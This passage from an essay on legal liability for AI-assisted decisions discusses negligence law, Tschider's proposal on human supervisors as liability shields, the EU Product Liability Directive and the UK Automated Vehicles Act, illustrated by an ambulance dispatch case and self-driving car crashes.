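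Courts compensate people who can prove that negligence harmed them, rather than charging companies the expected loss. Where the law requires proof that an ambulance would more likely than not have saved the patient, the families of all ten heart attack patients in the earlier example would lose their cases, and the company would pay nothing for three avoidable deaths. French courts can instead award part of the damages for a lost chance of survival, which is much closer to what the Hand formula assumes.

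Negligence law gives a company reasons both to keep records and to avoid keeping them. A detailed log can prove that staff took care or that they didn't, and the injured person usually has to prove negligence. A report of a near miss is riskier because it shows that the company knew about the danger. If the ambulance service had recorded eight corrected errors caused by old transcripts, the husband's lawyer would ask why it hadn't acted on them. American federal courts reduce this risk a little by refusing to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't protect a company that recorded a fault without fixing it.

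### Moving liability outside the loop

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that American law lets AI companies use supervisors as liability shields. A company writes into its contract or manual that a person must watch the system and correct it. When the system fails, the company cites that requirement to argue that the person failed too. Tschider's main example is Tesla, because its manuals tell drivers to stay ready to act at all times and it had won most of its Autopilot lawsuits at the time. The 2025 *Benavides* verdict against Tesla shows that this defense doesn't always succeed.

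Her remedy moves responsibility to the people who design, test and buy the system:

- **Developers** would have to make the system safe on the assumption that nobody is supervising it. They could count a supervisor as a safety measure only after showing that they had designed the system for one.
- **Organisations that license AI** would have to assess it first, and would be liable for the risks they knew about and accepted. Those that made no assessment would accept every risk.
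- **Individual users** would be liable only for reckless or intentional acts, not for ordinary carelessness.

Tschider wants courts to refuse to enforce contracts that pass liability to an individual. Under her proposal, an injured person would still have to show that the design was defective, so developers wouldn't have to pay for every injury regardless of fault. But the injured person wouldn't always have to describe a better design, which is nearly impossible without the company's documents.

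Tschider's rule about when a human supervisor counts as a safeguard is the best part of the proposal. Uber justified testing on public roads by relying on a person to take over in an emergency. Under the rule, Uber would have had to show that the car warned that person in time and that someone checked whether they were watching, and it could not have shown either.

Protecting supervisors from lawsuits can make them less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. But liability for carelessness probably does little to motivate dispatchers even now, since their employers pay the damages. They have stronger reasons to be careful, such as keeping their job and not wanting a stranger to die. Vasquez risked dismissal, prosecution and a death on her conscience, and she still looked away from the road. A chime after a few seconds of inattention is harder to ignore than a small chance of a terrible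 penalty.

Personal liability can also encourage the wrong kind of care. A dispatcher who fears a lawsuit has a reason to send an ambulance even for a sprained ankle, because a patient elsewhere who waits too long as a result is unlikely to trace the delay to that decision. Tschider doesn't excuse reckless users, and Vasquez's guilty plea to endangerment would fall within that exception because the offense requires recklessness in Arizona.

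A more serious difficulty is that developers don't control everything outside the loop. The ambulance service chose the 30 per cent threshold in call 617 and decided how many people to put on the shift. Tschider's rule for licensees covers these choices if the service knew the risk. The rule also makes those who never looked into the risk responsible for everything, which removes the usual advantage of not knowing.

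She would require developers to keep their design documents, including rejected designs, for at least ten years and to record their decisions about known risks. Lawyers could not keep those decisions secret. This would give injured people much better evidence, but engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their memos may stop writing candid ones. American accident investigation takes the opposite approach, with a federal statute that bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in damages suits. A company can therefore help investigators without building the case against itself, although litigants can still use the board's purely factual reports. The same division could work for AI, with logs open to both sides and candid analysis of them protected.

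### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind. Under the new Directive, software is a product, whether it comes on a disk or as an online service. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury and certain other losses that a defective product causes to individuals, even if the manufacturer was careful.

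If call 617 happened in an EU country, with software first sold after that date, the husband could claim directly against the software firm. Under the Directive, an act or omission by a third party, such as the dispatcher, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and neither does a contract that limits its liability. The firm could pay the husband and then try to recover part of the money from the ambulance service. This is a large change from the position Tschider describes, because the firm can no longer use the supervisor's role as a defence against the injured person's claim.

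The husband would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Under the Directive, if he presents a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if the firm fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

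A further presumption covers cases that are too technical for a claimant to prove. Htin describes it as a duty on the court to presume that the AI caused the harm, but the claimant must first show that a defect or causal link is likely. The husband might well meet that requirement by showing that the transcript was 22 seconds old at the moment of decision. The firm can then try to rebut the presumption.

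This gives the firm a financial reason to keep the log. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the presumption the husband has a 60 per cent chance of winning $1 million if the firm produces a log and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Losing the log saves the firm $300,000 on average. If the presumption raises his chance without the log to 80 per cent, losing the log instead costs the firm an average of $200,000.

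A firm that never kept a log is in a better position than one that hides its log, because a court can't order a firm to disclose a record that doesn't exist. The Directive's preamble addresses this by treating a product as non-compliant if it lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging duties for dispatch software start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for the Directive's first year or more, a provider can sell software that records very little without triggering that presumption.

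The Directive also does not apply when a dispatcher overrides a good recommendation, because the product worked. Each country's negligence law still governs claims against the ambulance service for understaffing or a badly chosen threshold, unless the service changed the software so much that it counts as a manufacturer.

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order deployers as well as providers to disclose information about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had influenced what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

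The proposal's withdrawal leaves a smaller gap for supervised decisions than it seems to, because the preamble already excluded cases in which the software only gave advice and a person then made the decision. Call 617 is such a case. The reasoning was that the harm could be traced to the human act. This assumes that the person who formally decides is the real cause, which Green and Tschider dispute.

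### Deciding in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before an accident happens. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the government can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation.

Under the Act, some vehicles have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they can take over. While the car drives itself, this person can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals them to take over, they become responsible for the driving once a set period has passed. Other vehicles have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee each journey.

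The waiting period addresses the main injustice of a last-moment warning. Under the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, a car must wait at least ten seconds for an unresponsive driver before it starts its emergency stop. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so no comparable rule would have treated it as a handover. But the Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because it covers authorised vehicles and hers was experimental and needed constant watching.

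An earlier law, from 2018, deals with compensation. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't need to find the crash data themselves, whereas the *Benavides* plaintiffs had to rely on a hacker to get it. The insurer needs the data to recover its money, and it is much better placed to get it because it handles many such claims and can refuse to cover a company that won't share its records.

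The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information from the authorities or mislead them, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers who agreed to do so can also be charged. Under such a law, the people who approved Cruise's report on the San Francisco dragging would have had to consider their own liability as well as the company's. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame, which makes it safer for engineers to be frank.

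Most of this has yet to take effect, because the government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The system also relies on the fact that either the car or the person is driving at any moment, and a log can show which. Dispatch has no such clear division. In call 617 the software made a recommendation, the form influenced the dispatcher's choice and the dispatcher pressed a key, all within a few seconds, so there was no handover to record. A dispatch law could still adopt the compensation rule. The ambulance service's insurer would pay the family first and then pursue the software firm for its share.
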